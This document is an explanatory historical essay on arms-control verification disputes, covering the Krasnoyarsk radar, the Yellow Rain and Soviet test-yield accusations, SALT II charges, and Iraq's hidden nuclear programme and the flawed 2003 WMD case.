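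On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an open violation, and that the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Hoffman doubts that they needed so long, because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memo. The memo contains no admission of the violation, but Katayev's note shows that Party staff understood by the end of 1986 that the radar was one. Workers had begun dismantling the radar by May 1990.

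### What the Soviet Union got for it

The radar never operated, and its buildings were still empty shells when work stopped. Complying with the treaty might not have closed the gap in early-warning coverage either, because the Soviet Union failed to finish any of the other new radars in the 1979 plan by the end of the 1980s. The gap was also not very dangerous. Podvig notes that the only American missiles able to exploit it were on submarines in the Pacific and were poorly suited to a disarming first strike.

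The political damage was greater. Moscow had spent years defending the ABM Treaty against SDI while repeating an account of its own radar that few American experts believed, even among supporters of arms control. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* noted in October 1989 that the violation had strengthened the case for SDI. The radar also delayed START, though nobody can say by how long, because the two sides also disagreed about missile defence. They signed the treaty in July 1991.

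Some Soviet citizens thought their government had given in too easily. After the newspaper *Rabochaya Tribuna* described the demolition, more than 100 readers wrote in, and the paper printed some of their letters in January 1991 (FBIS's *Alternative Uses for Krasnoyarsk Site Suggested*). One complained that the American radars in Greenland and Britain were still running. Others wanted to save the site and use it as a relay station, a new capital for Siberia or a centre for studying UFOs.

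The state news agency Sputnik reported that Russia was still testing a replacement radar in 2017, also in the Krasnoyarsk region. An inland site was legal by then because the United States had withdrawn from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

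## Wrong and unproven charges against the Soviet Union in the 1980s

From 1984 the Reagan administration sent Congress regular reports on Soviet non-compliance. Their many charges included building the Krasnoyarsk radar, waging toxin warfare through Soviet allies, testing nuclear weapons above an agreed limit and breaking the SALT II missile agreement. The administration was right about Krasnoyarsk and Sverdlovsk. But the toxin charge, which rested on laboratory results, and the testing charge, which rested on seismic readings, lost most of their support when other scientists checked the work.

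### The toxin charge

On 13 September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. He accused the Soviet Union of supplying its Vietnamese and Laotian allies with mycotoxins, poisons made by moulds. If he was right, the Soviet Union had violated both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Geneva Protocol.

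Most of the reports came from the Hmong, a highland people in Laos whom the CIA had armed during the Vietnam War. Some Hmong were still fighting the communist government. Refugees who reached Thailand described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that fell like rain and left people vomiting, bleeding and blistered. Khmer Rouge soldiers fighting the Vietnamese in Cambodia made similar claims. *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker 2001) reports 260 alleged attacks and at least 6,500 alleged deaths in Laos alone by the end of 1981.

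American laboratories found no known chemical weapon in the samples. In July 1981 an army toxicologist, Sharon Watson, suggested that the symptoms matched those of trichothecenes, a family of mycotoxins. A University of Minnesota laboratory then reported three trichothecenes in a leaf and stem from Cambodia. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) showed from declassified documents that this single unconfirmed result was all the physical evidence Haig had when he spoke. The leaf came from an area where Khmer Rouge soldiers had fallen ill after drinking the water, but they had seen no aircraft spraying. An American embassy doctor who examined the patients thought they probably had malaria or other natural diseases, and perhaps battle fatigue. Watson and her colleagues considered it "ill-advised" to publish the result without further tests, but Richard Burt, a senior State Department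 official, was more concerned with "securing the maximum impact from this issue".

More positive results came from Minnesota and from a laboratory at Rutgers University. Britain, France and Canada publicly supported the charge. Laos and Vietnam refused to admit a UN team, which reported in December 1982 that it could neither call the allegations proven nor dismiss the circumstantial evidence.

### Pollen and bees

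In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, looked at some of the yellow material under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries eventually examined at least 100 samples and found the same in all of them. American officials replied that the Soviets had added the pollen on purpose, to carry the poison into the lungs, and Watson called it a "very clever mixture".

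Matthew Meselson, who later traced the Sverdlovsk outbreak, doubted this. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia, and that no two spots had the same mix, even on the same leaf. That would be very odd for something made in a Soviet factory. In April 1983 Meselson and a colleague described the spots by telephone to Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied honeybees in Thailand. Seeley concluded that they were bee droppings. The pollen grains were hollow, as they are after a bee digests them.

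Bees can produce something that people could mistake for a spray from an aircraft. In March 1984 Meselson, Seeley and a Thai bee specialist, Pongthep Akratanakul, watched a great number of wild bees leave their nests near Chiang Mai and fly too high to be easily seen. Within minutes the bees had covered an acre or more with hundreds of thousands of yellow droppings. Refugees who said they had witnessed attacks identified bee droppings as the poison. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson 2008) reports that villagers in eastern China had made the same mistake in 1976.

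Other laboratories could not confirm the toxin findings either. The US Army's own laboratory tested 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks and found no trichothecenes. British, French and Swedish laboratories found none in theirs. The Minnesota laboratory's highest reading was 143 parts per million of a trichothecene called T-2, but the American and British government laboratories detected none in their portions of the same sample. The Minnesota laboratory had worked with much larger quantities of the same toxins for years, so traces left on its equipment could have caused false positives.

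The early interviews were just as weak. American army doctors had relied on Hmong interpreters to pick out refugees who said they had seen attacks, and their questionnaire assumed that an attack had happened. From 1983 to 1986 a joint team from the State and Defense departments checked the stories more carefully. One man who had earlier described seeing six deaths now said he had only heard about them. A former resistance commander had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly taken place, and had never seen one. In November 1985 the team reported that the information was too "incomplete or implausible" to support a conclusion. The government did not publish this finding, and Meselson obtained the telegrams through the Freedom of Information Act.

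### What defenders of the charge still say

The United States has never withdrawn the accusation, as ADST's *Yellow Rain in Southeast Asia* (2021) notes. Katz and Singer gave the fullest later defence of it in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain*. They reviewed more than 8,500 pages of declassified documents and scored 12 blocks of evidence for reliability and for how well each supported rival explanations. They concluded that someone had used chemical or toxin weapons, but could not identify the agent or who was responsible.

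They argue that bees cannot account for the reports of other colours, for the quarter of alleged attacks that involved no aircraft, or for the 69 alleged attacks in Afghanistan. They also found that refugees' reports from 1979 to 1982 matched other intelligence, such as known battles and flights, more than 60 per cent of the time. But this mainly confirms that there was fighting, which nobody disputes. Shell blasts, smoke and tear gas can cause many of the reported symptoms. In 1991 Robert Gates, then the nominee to head the CIA, admitted that the agency's allegation about Afghanistan had been false.

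Defenders also argue that the toxins had decayed before the government laboratories tested for them. Tucker cites a US Navy researcher who found that trichothecenes disappear from the surface of a leaf in less than a week. That would explain the negative results, but it makes some of the positive ones harder to believe. The sample that gave the Minnesota laboratory its highest reading arrived there seven months after the alleged attack.

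The two sides even disagree about the results of the blood and urine tests. Katz and Singer report that 26 of 146 alleged victims tested positive for trichothecenes and that every control sample was negative. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 army intelligence report in which 24 of 146 controls tested positive. Because both totals are 146, the two accounts may describe the same people under different labels. Nobody can repeat the tests because the samples no longer exist.

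The charge that the yellow material was a Soviet toxin weapon was false. The broader claim that some chemical weapon was used in Laos or Cambodia remains unproven and looks weak, because nobody recovered a chemical shell or rocket from hundreds of alleged attacks. Ken Alibek, the defector from Biopreparat, doubted that the Soviet Union could have made large amounts of mycotoxins without his knowing, though he did not know about all of its secret work.

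### Nuclear test yields

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, more than ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States did not ratify it until 1990, but both governments said they would observe the limit from 1976. In 1987 Reagan told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from the seismic waves they produced. An explosion's seismic magnitude, *m*, rises with the logarithm of its yield, *Y*, in kilotons. For the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, seismologists later calculated

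*m* = 4.48 + 0.79 log₁₀ *Y*

so a 150-kiloton test there has a magnitude of about 6.2. But the Americans had originally worked out the relationship from tests with known yields, and calibrated it for Nevada. The rock deep under Nevada is hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy. The Kazakh site lies on old, cold rock that transmits the waves well, so the same bomb looks bigger there.

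If this difference added 0.3 to the magnitude, for example, an analyst who ignored it would overestimate the yield by a factor of about 2.4 (10^(0.3/0.79)). An analyst who corrected for only part of it could still mistake a legal test for a violation.

| Amount subtracted from the magnitude | Estimated yield of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 360 kilotons |
| 0.1 | 270 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 200 kilotons |
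| 0.3 | 150 kilotons |

In 1977 the United States began to apply a correction to its estimates of Soviet nuclear test yields, and critics suspected that it had done so to clear the Soviet Union. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complains that tests which had looked like 300 kilotons suddenly complied. In an article included in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983), Senator Malcolm Wallop wrote that scientists had dropped the old method because its results were unpleasant. The correction was justified and did not go far enough, though it was reasonable to be suspicious of a change that cleared the accused. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the charges of cheating on a failure to allow properly for the geology.

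Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, recalls that six US agencies split evenly in 1987. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the defence secretary's office and the arms control agency thought the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, but the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA disagreed. Reagan sided with the first group. Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing that year, believes the process was political and was meant to relieve pressure on Washington to accept Gorbachev's proposal for a complete test ban.

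In May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* that about ten of more than 200 Soviet explosions since 1974 had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. This would be expected if both countries tested up to the limit, because random error makes about half of all 150-kiloton tests look slightly too big. The office judged the Soviet tests consistent with compliance.

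Random errors in yield estimates were unlikely to hide repeated large violations. Even if estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to be 150 kilotons or less. The chance that three such tests in a row would all appear that small was about 1 in 64,000. Random errors tend to cancel out over many tests, but a calibration error shifts every estimate in the same direction, so the report recommended measuring explosions of known yield at each test site.

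In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one nuclear explosion at its test site. The Americans used a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the engineers calculate the explosion's yield from how fast the cable shortens. The Soviet Union also disclosed the yields of five earlier tests. The new data supported the larger geological correction, and in 1990 the first Bush administration dropped the charge.

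The false accusation had helped delay the treaty. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban exaggerated the uncertainty of seismic measurements and presented it as a fatal flaw. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the two presidents signed new verification rules for the treaty and its companion on peaceful nuclear explosions on 1 June 1990. Ratification followed that year.

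### SALT II and the end of its limits

The SALT II agreement of 1979 capped each side's long-range missiles and bombers. The Senate never approved it, but both countries said they would observe its limits. Two of the American charges depended on how one interpreted the text.

One charge concerned telemetry, the data that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. SALT II allowed encryption unless it impeded verification, and the Soviet Union encrypted almost all its telemetry. The Soviets asked which data the Americans needed, but the Americans would not say, because the answer would have revealed what their listening stations could pick up.

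The other charge concerned the SS-25 missile. Each side could develop one new type of intercontinental missile, and the Soviet Union had already used its allowance on the SS-24. It described the SS-25 as a modernised SS-13. Modernising a missile was legal if its length, diameter, launch weight and throw-weight (the weight it could carry to a target) changed by no more than 5 per cent. Wallop claimed that the throw-weight differed by more than 200 per cent. Soviet officials replied that the Americans had underestimated what the SS-13 could carry. This charge was stronger than the one about telemetry, and the American government still listed the SS-25 as a violation in 1993.

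On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the SALT limits, citing Soviet violations as a main reason. That November the United States put one more converted B-52 into service, which took it over the limit of 1,320 multiple-warhead missiles and bombers with cruise missiles. The Soviet Union said it would keep to the limits for the time being. The agreement's original term had already run out, so Reagan might have dropped it anyway, but he could use the charges to present the decision as a response to cheating.

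### Why good evidence still produces false alarms

Honest states usually outnumber cheats, so even a fairly reliable test can produce many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 states cheat, and that a test flags 80 per cent of cheats and 10 per cent of honest states. It will produce 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so only 47 per cent of the alarms will be correct. If the false-alarm rate falls to 5 per cent, there will be 45 false alarms, and 64 per cent of all alarms will be correct.

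Watching one state for many kinds of violation makes a false alarm more likely. If each of ten independent checks has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, an honest state has a 40 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm.

A second, independent test makes accusations much more reliable. In the first example, a second test of the same quality would leave 64 cheats and nine honest states under suspicion, so 88 per cent of accusations would be right. But this works only if the two tests don't share a source of error. Hundreds of seismic readings could not confirm one another because analysts interpreted all of them with the same faulty calibration. The yellow rain interviews had a similar flaw, because the interviewers assumed from the start that the attacks were real. The American and British governments made related mistakes about Iraq in 2003.

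Stricter proof also lets more cheats escape, with 20 of the 100 going undetected under one test and 36 under two. *Weapons of War or Ravages of Nature* (1992), a commentary on investigations of chemical and biological attacks, warns that if accusers must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, some violators will "literally get away with murder". Douglas Feith, a former Reagan official whom Tucker quotes, argued that waiting for scientific certainty about yellow rain would have put thousands of lives at risk. The Soviet biological programme is good evidence for his general point, since it ran for years while Western governments lacked proof.

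Feith's argument is a better reason to ask questions than to impose penalties. Tucker suggests that governments should need only a balance of evidence to voice concern or request an inspection, but something closer to the proof required in a criminal trial before they punish anyone. A 47 per cent chance of cheating would easily justify an inspection, which burdens an honest state fairly little. But in 1981 the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to carry one out.

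## Iraq: secret work before 1991, disbelieved disarmament after it

Before the Gulf War of 1991, Western governments missed most of an Iraqi nuclear weapons programme that employed thousands of people. When they invaded in 2003, they were sure that Iraq had weapons it had destroyed 12 years earlier. Iraq's lies about its old programmes had made its later denials hard to believe.

### Enrichment in secret

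Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs checks, called safeguards, to verify that their civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. The treaty allows members to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235. Power reactors need a share of a few per cent and bombs need about 90 per cent, so a state that enriches openly must let the IAEA measure what it produces.

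Late in 1979 the head of Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha told colleagues that Saddam Hussein wanted the work to take a more "strategic" direction, which they understood to mean weapons, according to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study that draws on recordings of Saddam's meetings. On 7 June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor at the centre. Iraqi officials later told inspectors that this attack had made them start a secret programme, according to *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Davis and Kay, two members of the inspection teams. That was partly an excuse, given the instructions of 1979, but the bombing did change the method. Iraq gave up on reactors, which are easy to find and bomb, and in January 1982 set up an office to enrich uranium in secret.

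Iraq's main method of enriching uranium was electromagnetic separation. A machine called a calutron sends a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field, which bends the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than uranium-238, so the two land in different collectors. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and later replaced them with more efficient methods. Intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts all overlooked the possibility that anyone would go back to them.

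Iraq had good reasons to do so. The American designs were no longer secret, and any research laboratory could buy the materials, vacuum parts and electronics without an export licence. The magnets weighed more than 50 tons each, but Iraq ordered their iron cores from a European foundry in a rough shape that would not arouse suspicion, and finished them in Iraq. It also had plenty of cheap hydroelectric power. The main plant, at Tarmiya north of Baghdad, had no air defences or rings of fences that would have marked it out, because the whole surrounding area was a military zone. Modern computer controls kept the machines running longer than experts thought possible.

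Gsponer (2001), an outsider, writes in *Iraq's calutrons* that he had worked out Iraq's interest in this method of enriching uranium by 1979, but he did not write a report on it until 1995.

The IAEA's inspectors visited Tuwaitha throughout the 1980s to check the fuel of the declared reactors, while Iraqi scientists developed calutrons elsewhere on the same site. Iraq also secretly made about three grams of plutonium in a safeguarded reactor, using a fuel bundle meant only for display. Safeguards covered only material a state declared, and Mohamed ElBaradei, who later headed the agency, compared the agency to "a beat cop with a blindfold". The agency could demand a special inspection but had never done so, and no member state asked it to demand one in Iraq. Its directors also refused on principle to work with intelligence agencies.

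Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed, were harder to hide because Iraq needed foreign help to build them. German engineers brought European designs to Baghdad in August 1988, and Iraq bought special steel and machine tools from Western suppliers. Western agencies noticed some of this. A 1989 American estimate recorded that the agencies disagreed about how close Iraq was to a bomb. In April 1991, about two months before inspectors found the calutrons, a senior American military intelligence official still told Congress that knowledge of the programme was "good at the strategic level", according to the Wilson Center's *Proliferation Watch* (2013).

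### How close Iraq came to a bomb

Davis and Kay estimated that the programme was worth $5–10 billion over ten years and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Tarmiya alone was to cost $2–3 billion, and Iraq was building a duplicate further north. They judged that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one bomb, but their own figures suggest Iraq would have needed longer.

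| Tarmiya | Design | When the war began in January 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Main separators | 70 | 8 running, 17 in assembly |
| Beam current | 150 milliamps | approaching 100 in one separator |
| Share of time in operation | 55% | 15 to 25% in the same separator |
| Output | 15–30 kg a year, enriched above 90% | about 0.6 kg in total, enriched to 4% on average |

If the 25 separators that were running or in assembly had all worked as designed, they would have produced 5 to 11 kg of bomb-grade uranium a year. A bomb needed about 15 kg, so the wait would have been roughly 17 to 34 months, close to the published estimate. But output depends on beam current and running time, and on those measures the separator in the table was achieving only 18 to 30 per cent of its design output. At that level, 25 separators would have needed more than four and a half years to make enough for one bomb. Iraq was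 still adding and improving machines, so the actual wait would probably have been somewhere in between. Iraq also had no working bomb design, only test results and calculations for an implosion weapon, and it was having trouble with detonators.

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of military industry, ordered a bomb within six months. As a short cut, it would be made from the enriched fuel of the safeguarded research reactors. The plan called for 50 centrifuges to enrich the fuel further. Iraq had only one working, on a test stand, according to the Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*, part of the 2004 report by the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion. Defectors later claimed that in January 1991 Iraq had been within three months of exploding a nuclear device, as the U.S. Naval Institute (1996) reported. That is very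 unlikely with only one working centrifuge.

Saddam therefore got nothing usable from the secret nuclear work, and an unfinished bomb could not protect him in 1991. His scientists were baffled that he had invaded Kuwait just as they were making progress. But Iraq hid the programme successfully. Outsiders took about nine and a half years, counting from January 1982, to get convincing evidence of the main enrichment effort, and they got it only because Saddam had started and lost a war. Two historians of the programme, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer and Gudrun Harrer, think Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons in the 1990s if he had not invaded Kuwait.

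Chemical weapons had served Saddam Hussein much better. Iraq used them openly and on a large scale against Iran in the 1980s, in breach of the Geneva Protocol, and its leaders believed the weapons had saved the country from defeat.

### Discovery and the Additional Protocol

UN Security Council Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire in April 1991, ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 km. The IAEA handled the nuclear part and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), the rest. Inspectors had the right to go anywhere.

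A UN document reproduced by FAS shows that Iraq's first declaration left out the weapons design centre at Al Atheer, both centrifuge sites, and Tarmiya and its twin. American bombers had already hit Tarmiya, but largely by luck. A pilot diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at its biggest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people rushing to carry equipment out. The bombing campaign missed the two centrifuge sites because its planners did not know about them.

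Inspections began on 15 May 1991. During the first visit an engineer fled Iraq and described a huge electromagnetic project. Meanwhile, Iraqi crews near Tuwaitha and Tarmiya repeatedly buried large round metal objects, dug them up and moved them. On 23 June inspectors tried to enter a military base where some of these objects were stored. Guards kept them out for three days, and by then the base was empty.

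On 28 June the inspectors arrived without warning at another base, near Fallujah. The guards refused to let them search it but allowed a few of them to climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove 30 km around the base, caught up with the convoy and photographed the calutron parts. Iraqi security men fired at them and searched them, but the team kept the film. Within days Iraq admitted to its enrichment programme. In September inspectors found Iraq's bomb design papers in Baghdad, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days. While they were held, they read documents to headquarters over the telephone.

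What inspectors found in Iraq led to a reform of safeguards for every country. Braut-Hegghammer (2023), a political scientist at the University of Oslo, calls the Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's board approved in 1997, a direct consequence of those findings. A state that adopts the protocol has to declare far more, including nuclear research and the manufacture of key equipment even where no nuclear material is present. It must also admit inspectors at short notice to places other than those with declared nuclear material, where they can take samples to look for traces of secret work.

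Such rules would have let inspectors enter the other buildings at Tuwaitha in the 1980s, but inspectors would still have needed a tip to find Tarmiya. The protocol is also voluntary. North Korea, which pursued nuclear weapons while a member of the same treaty, never adopted it.

### Weapons destroyed without witnesses

Resolution 687 made disarmament a condition for lifting the UN's economic sanctions. Iraq had imported about 70 per cent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals, and late in 1991 Tariq Aziz, one of Saddam's senior ministers, told colleagues that the country was collapsing. But Iraq had no guarantee that the sanctions would be lifted if it complied, because the Security Council would decide when it had done enough, and several Council members had just been at war with Iraq.

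In the spring of 1991 Iraqi weapons scientists advised declaring everything, because they did not think they could hide programmes with thousands of employees. Kamel overruled them and told them to declare only what outsiders already knew. Intelligence officers complained in memos that they could not keep up the cover stories for long. Saddam at first wanted to continue the weapons work as well as hide it, and Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge programme, recalled an order to resume it immediately after the war. The threat of renewed attack soon changed Saddam's mind.

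Iraq still had thousands of chemical weapons and some biological ones that the inspectors did not know about. Its leaders feared that admitting to them would bring an attack, so in 1991 they had the weapons secretly burned, blown up or poured into the ground, and got rid of most of the records.

Iraq's destruction of the weapons was real disarmament, but it violated the resolution, which required UN supervision. It also left Iraq unable to prove what it had done, because the inspectors were trying to account for every rocket and warhead and nobody could show how many there had been. After his capture, Saddam told American interrogators that destroying the weapons without the UN had been a mistake.

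In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was hiding things mainly to keep its future options open, and much less because it feared revealing its past. That was sensible after a summer of truck chases, but Braut-Hegghammer found that the agency never seriously reconsidered it. As early as 1992, UN inspectors were privately telling Washington and London that Iraq no longer threatened its region and that the remaining work was essentially accounting. Some suspicions had already turned out to be wrong. The IAEA's tenth inspection searched a site where UNSCOM thought there might be an underground reactor for making plutonium and found no trace of one, according to a report held by the United Nations.

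### Kamel's defection and the end of inspections

Iraq kept denying that it had ever had a biological weapons programme. Early in 1995 UN officials confronted it with strong evidence. Aziz wanted to admit everything, but Kamel warned that this would reopen every file, since officials had written the chemical declarations to cover up the biological work. As a compromise, Iraq admitted in July that it had made large quantities of biological agents but claimed, implausibly, that it had never put them into weapons.

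On 7 August 1995 Kamel fled to Jordan after quarrelling with Saddam's relatives. Within days he was telling UN inspectors and American intelligence about biological warheads, the crash nuclear programme and a network of European suppliers. Saddam's officials did not know how much he would reveal, so they decided to release almost everything. To blame Kamel for hiding the material, they packed documents, videotapes and centrifuge parts into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on his chicken farm, and gave the inspectors a hint.

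The CIA later judged that this clumsy disclosure was a genuine attempt to tell the truth. But the boxes contained evidence of work that the UN had never suspected, so Western governments concluded at the time that Iraq was even better at deception than they had thought. The CIA reviewed its mistakes in *Misreading Intentions* (January 2006), which beSpacific's *National Security Archive FOIA Request Surfaces WMD Document* describes. In a passage quoted by PJ Media (2012), the CIA concedes that Iraq's statements were mostly accurate by the end of 1995.

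After that the inspectors found little new. One former UNSCOM inspector, writing in Dawn, took this to mean that the Iraqis "were hiding things better". He pointed out that Iraq had never accounted for tons of material for making nerve agent, anthrax and botulinum toxin. The gaps were real, but his argument left Iraq no way to clear itself, because he would have concluded that it was cheating whether or not inspectors found anything. The nuclear accounting was more complete. According to the Acronym Institute, the IAEA had accounted for all the important nuclear material and removed everything usable in a weapon.

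Meanwhile, Iraq was losing its reasons to cooperate. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said that the United States disagreed with countries that wanted to lift sanctions if Iraq met its disarmament obligations. UNSCOM began to investigate Iraq's past concealment and asked to see military sites and Saddam's palaces. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, and in October the US Congress made removing Saddam official policy. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before four days of American and British air strikes. Koch and colleagues call the strikes counterproductive. No inspector returned for almost four years.

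For a while, Iraq gained more from defiance than it had from cooperation. Since late 1996 the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme had let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine, and Saddam's government took a share of the money. By the end of 1999 Iraq was close to escaping the sanctions in practice, according to the CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), another part of the Iraq Survey Group's report. But Saddam did not use this freedom to rebuild his arsenal. When some scientists proposed new weapons projects, officials turned them down because they would violate UN resolutions. Only the inspectors could have confirmed this restraint, and Saddam had expelled them.

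### The accusations of 2002 and 2003

In 2002 the American government said that Iraq was hiding stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding its nuclear programme. The World (2012) reports that intelligence analysts warned Saddam would probably have a nuclear weapon within a decade.

Iraq had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for centrifuges, and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said they were "only really suited" to nuclear weapons work. The Energy Department, whose experts knew most about enrichment, correctly said before the war that the tubes were a better match for ordinary artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence office agreed.

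The story that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger rested on forged documents. Iraq had bought uranium ore concentrate from Niger in 1981, but the Iraq Survey Group found no sign that it had tried to get uranium abroad after 1991. The group found a letter from May 2001 in which the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi said it had turned down an offer of uranium, reportedly from the Congo, because of the sanctions.

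The claim that Iraq made germs in mobile laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi informant in Germany code-named Curveball. Documents collected in *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) show that he invented it. After the invasion, American officials presented captured trailers as the missing laboratories. The trailers were not biological laboratories, as the *Washington Post* reported in April 2006 ("Lacking Biolabs, Trailers Carried Case for War", listed in the Commonwealth Institute's *War Report*).

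Inspectors returned in November 2002 under a new resolution, which also required Iraq to submit a full declaration within weeks. Iraq produced thousands of pages, but its officials were so afraid of appearing to confess that they removed some details they had declared in the 1990s. Critics saw the gaps as more concealment. Other precautions also backfired. One order barred staff from mentioning nerve gas in any communication, to avoid being misunderstood. American intelligence took internal messages about complying with inspections as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, according to a Pentagon study reported by OODA Loop.

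Hans Blix, who led the new UN inspection body, recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to supply evidence. His teams found one violation, missiles that could fly about 30 km beyond the permitted range, and were having them dismantled when the war began. Iraq also investigated the American charges itself and gave the results to the IAEA. The agency took weeks to report them to the Security Council, and by then it was too late to matter.

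Historians disagree about whether these mistakes caused the war. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into those who stress fear of Iraqi weapons and terrorism and those who stress a wish to preserve American dominance. A post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva argues for the first view, that the United States mainly wanted to stop a suspected nuclear programme before it changed the balance of power. There is good evidence that the decision did not depend on what inspectors found. President George W. Bush said in April 2002 that he had made up his mind that Saddam had to go, and in March 2003 he said privately that American forces would enter Iraq even if Saddam left.

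The CIA's public paper on Iraqi weapons was supposed to summarise a secret intelligence estimate of October 2002, but Prados (2008), in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, found a draft of the paper from July, before Congress had asked for the estimate. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the two texts and accused the intelligence agencies of misrepresenting their own findings. The Silberman-Robb Commission, an official inquiry, found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence and concluded that they "were simply wrong". Both could be largely true, since analysts may have sincerely believed that Iraq had weapons, while the public version made them sound more certain than they were.

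### What the searchers found

The invasion began on 20 March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group began work that May, at first under David Kay, who had led the truck chase in 1991. He later told Congress that everyone had been wrong about Iraq's weapons.

The group's 2004 report found that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it had declined since. Most of Iraq's other banned weapons had also been eliminated that year. Two scientists had kept enrichment documents and parts, hoping to use them again. In 2002 Iraq was acquiring magnet and carbon-fibre equipment that could have helped a centrifuge programme, but the group found no link to one.

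The group also concluded that Saddam meant to rebuild some of his weapons once sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran. The evidence for this is weaker, because he had no written plan and no staff working on one. The conclusion rests largely on what captured officials said about his wishes, and many of them feared prosecution and had reason to blame him. But it is plausible, and if it is right, pressure on Iraq still served a purpose after the weapons were gone.

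By 2012 the war had killed 4,486 American and 318 allied troops, according to Time. Counts drawn mainly from press reports put violent deaths among Iraqi civilians above 100,000, and the true number is probably higher. The United States spent roughly $800 billion on the war up to 2014, not counting later care for veterans. Koch and colleagues grant that the invasion settled whether Iraq had complied, but describe the toll as "enormous". Saddam fell from power within weeks of the invasion and was executed in 2006.

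### The cheater's dilemma

Iraq had disarmed but failed to prove it. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that its leaders had no good option. Revealing more about their old weapons proved that their earlier declarations were false and gave their enemies new reasons to keep the sanctions, but the gaps left by revealing less also kept the sanctions in place. Some of the missing records were dangerous in themselves because Iraq had tested biological weapons on political prisoners, and officials talked among themselves about the Nuremberg trials.

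The dilemma can be put as a simple inequality. Let *v* be the value of getting sanctions lifted, *c* the cost of the punishment and suspicion that a confession brings, and *q*₁ and *q*₀ the chances of relief with and without the confession. Confessing pays only if

(*q*₁ − *q*₀)*v* > *c*

To illustrate with invented numbers, if sanctions relief were worth 100 to Iraq and the harm from confessing were 20, a confession would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of relief by more than 20 percentage points. In the summer of 1995, when France and Russia wanted to ease the sanctions, a confession might have done that. After Albright's 1997 speech, it could hardly raise the chance at all, so confessing was not worthwhile even if it would do Iraq very little harm. Other governments can make honesty more attractive by limiting the punishment for old violations or by promising a definite reward,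 but they did neither in Iraq's case.

The dilemma was worse because Saddam did not fully control his officials. When he ordered full cooperation in 2002, ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to obey. Some still refused, and others had buried documents in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for the regime to fall. Several of his most senior colleagues did not believe him when he told them Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction.

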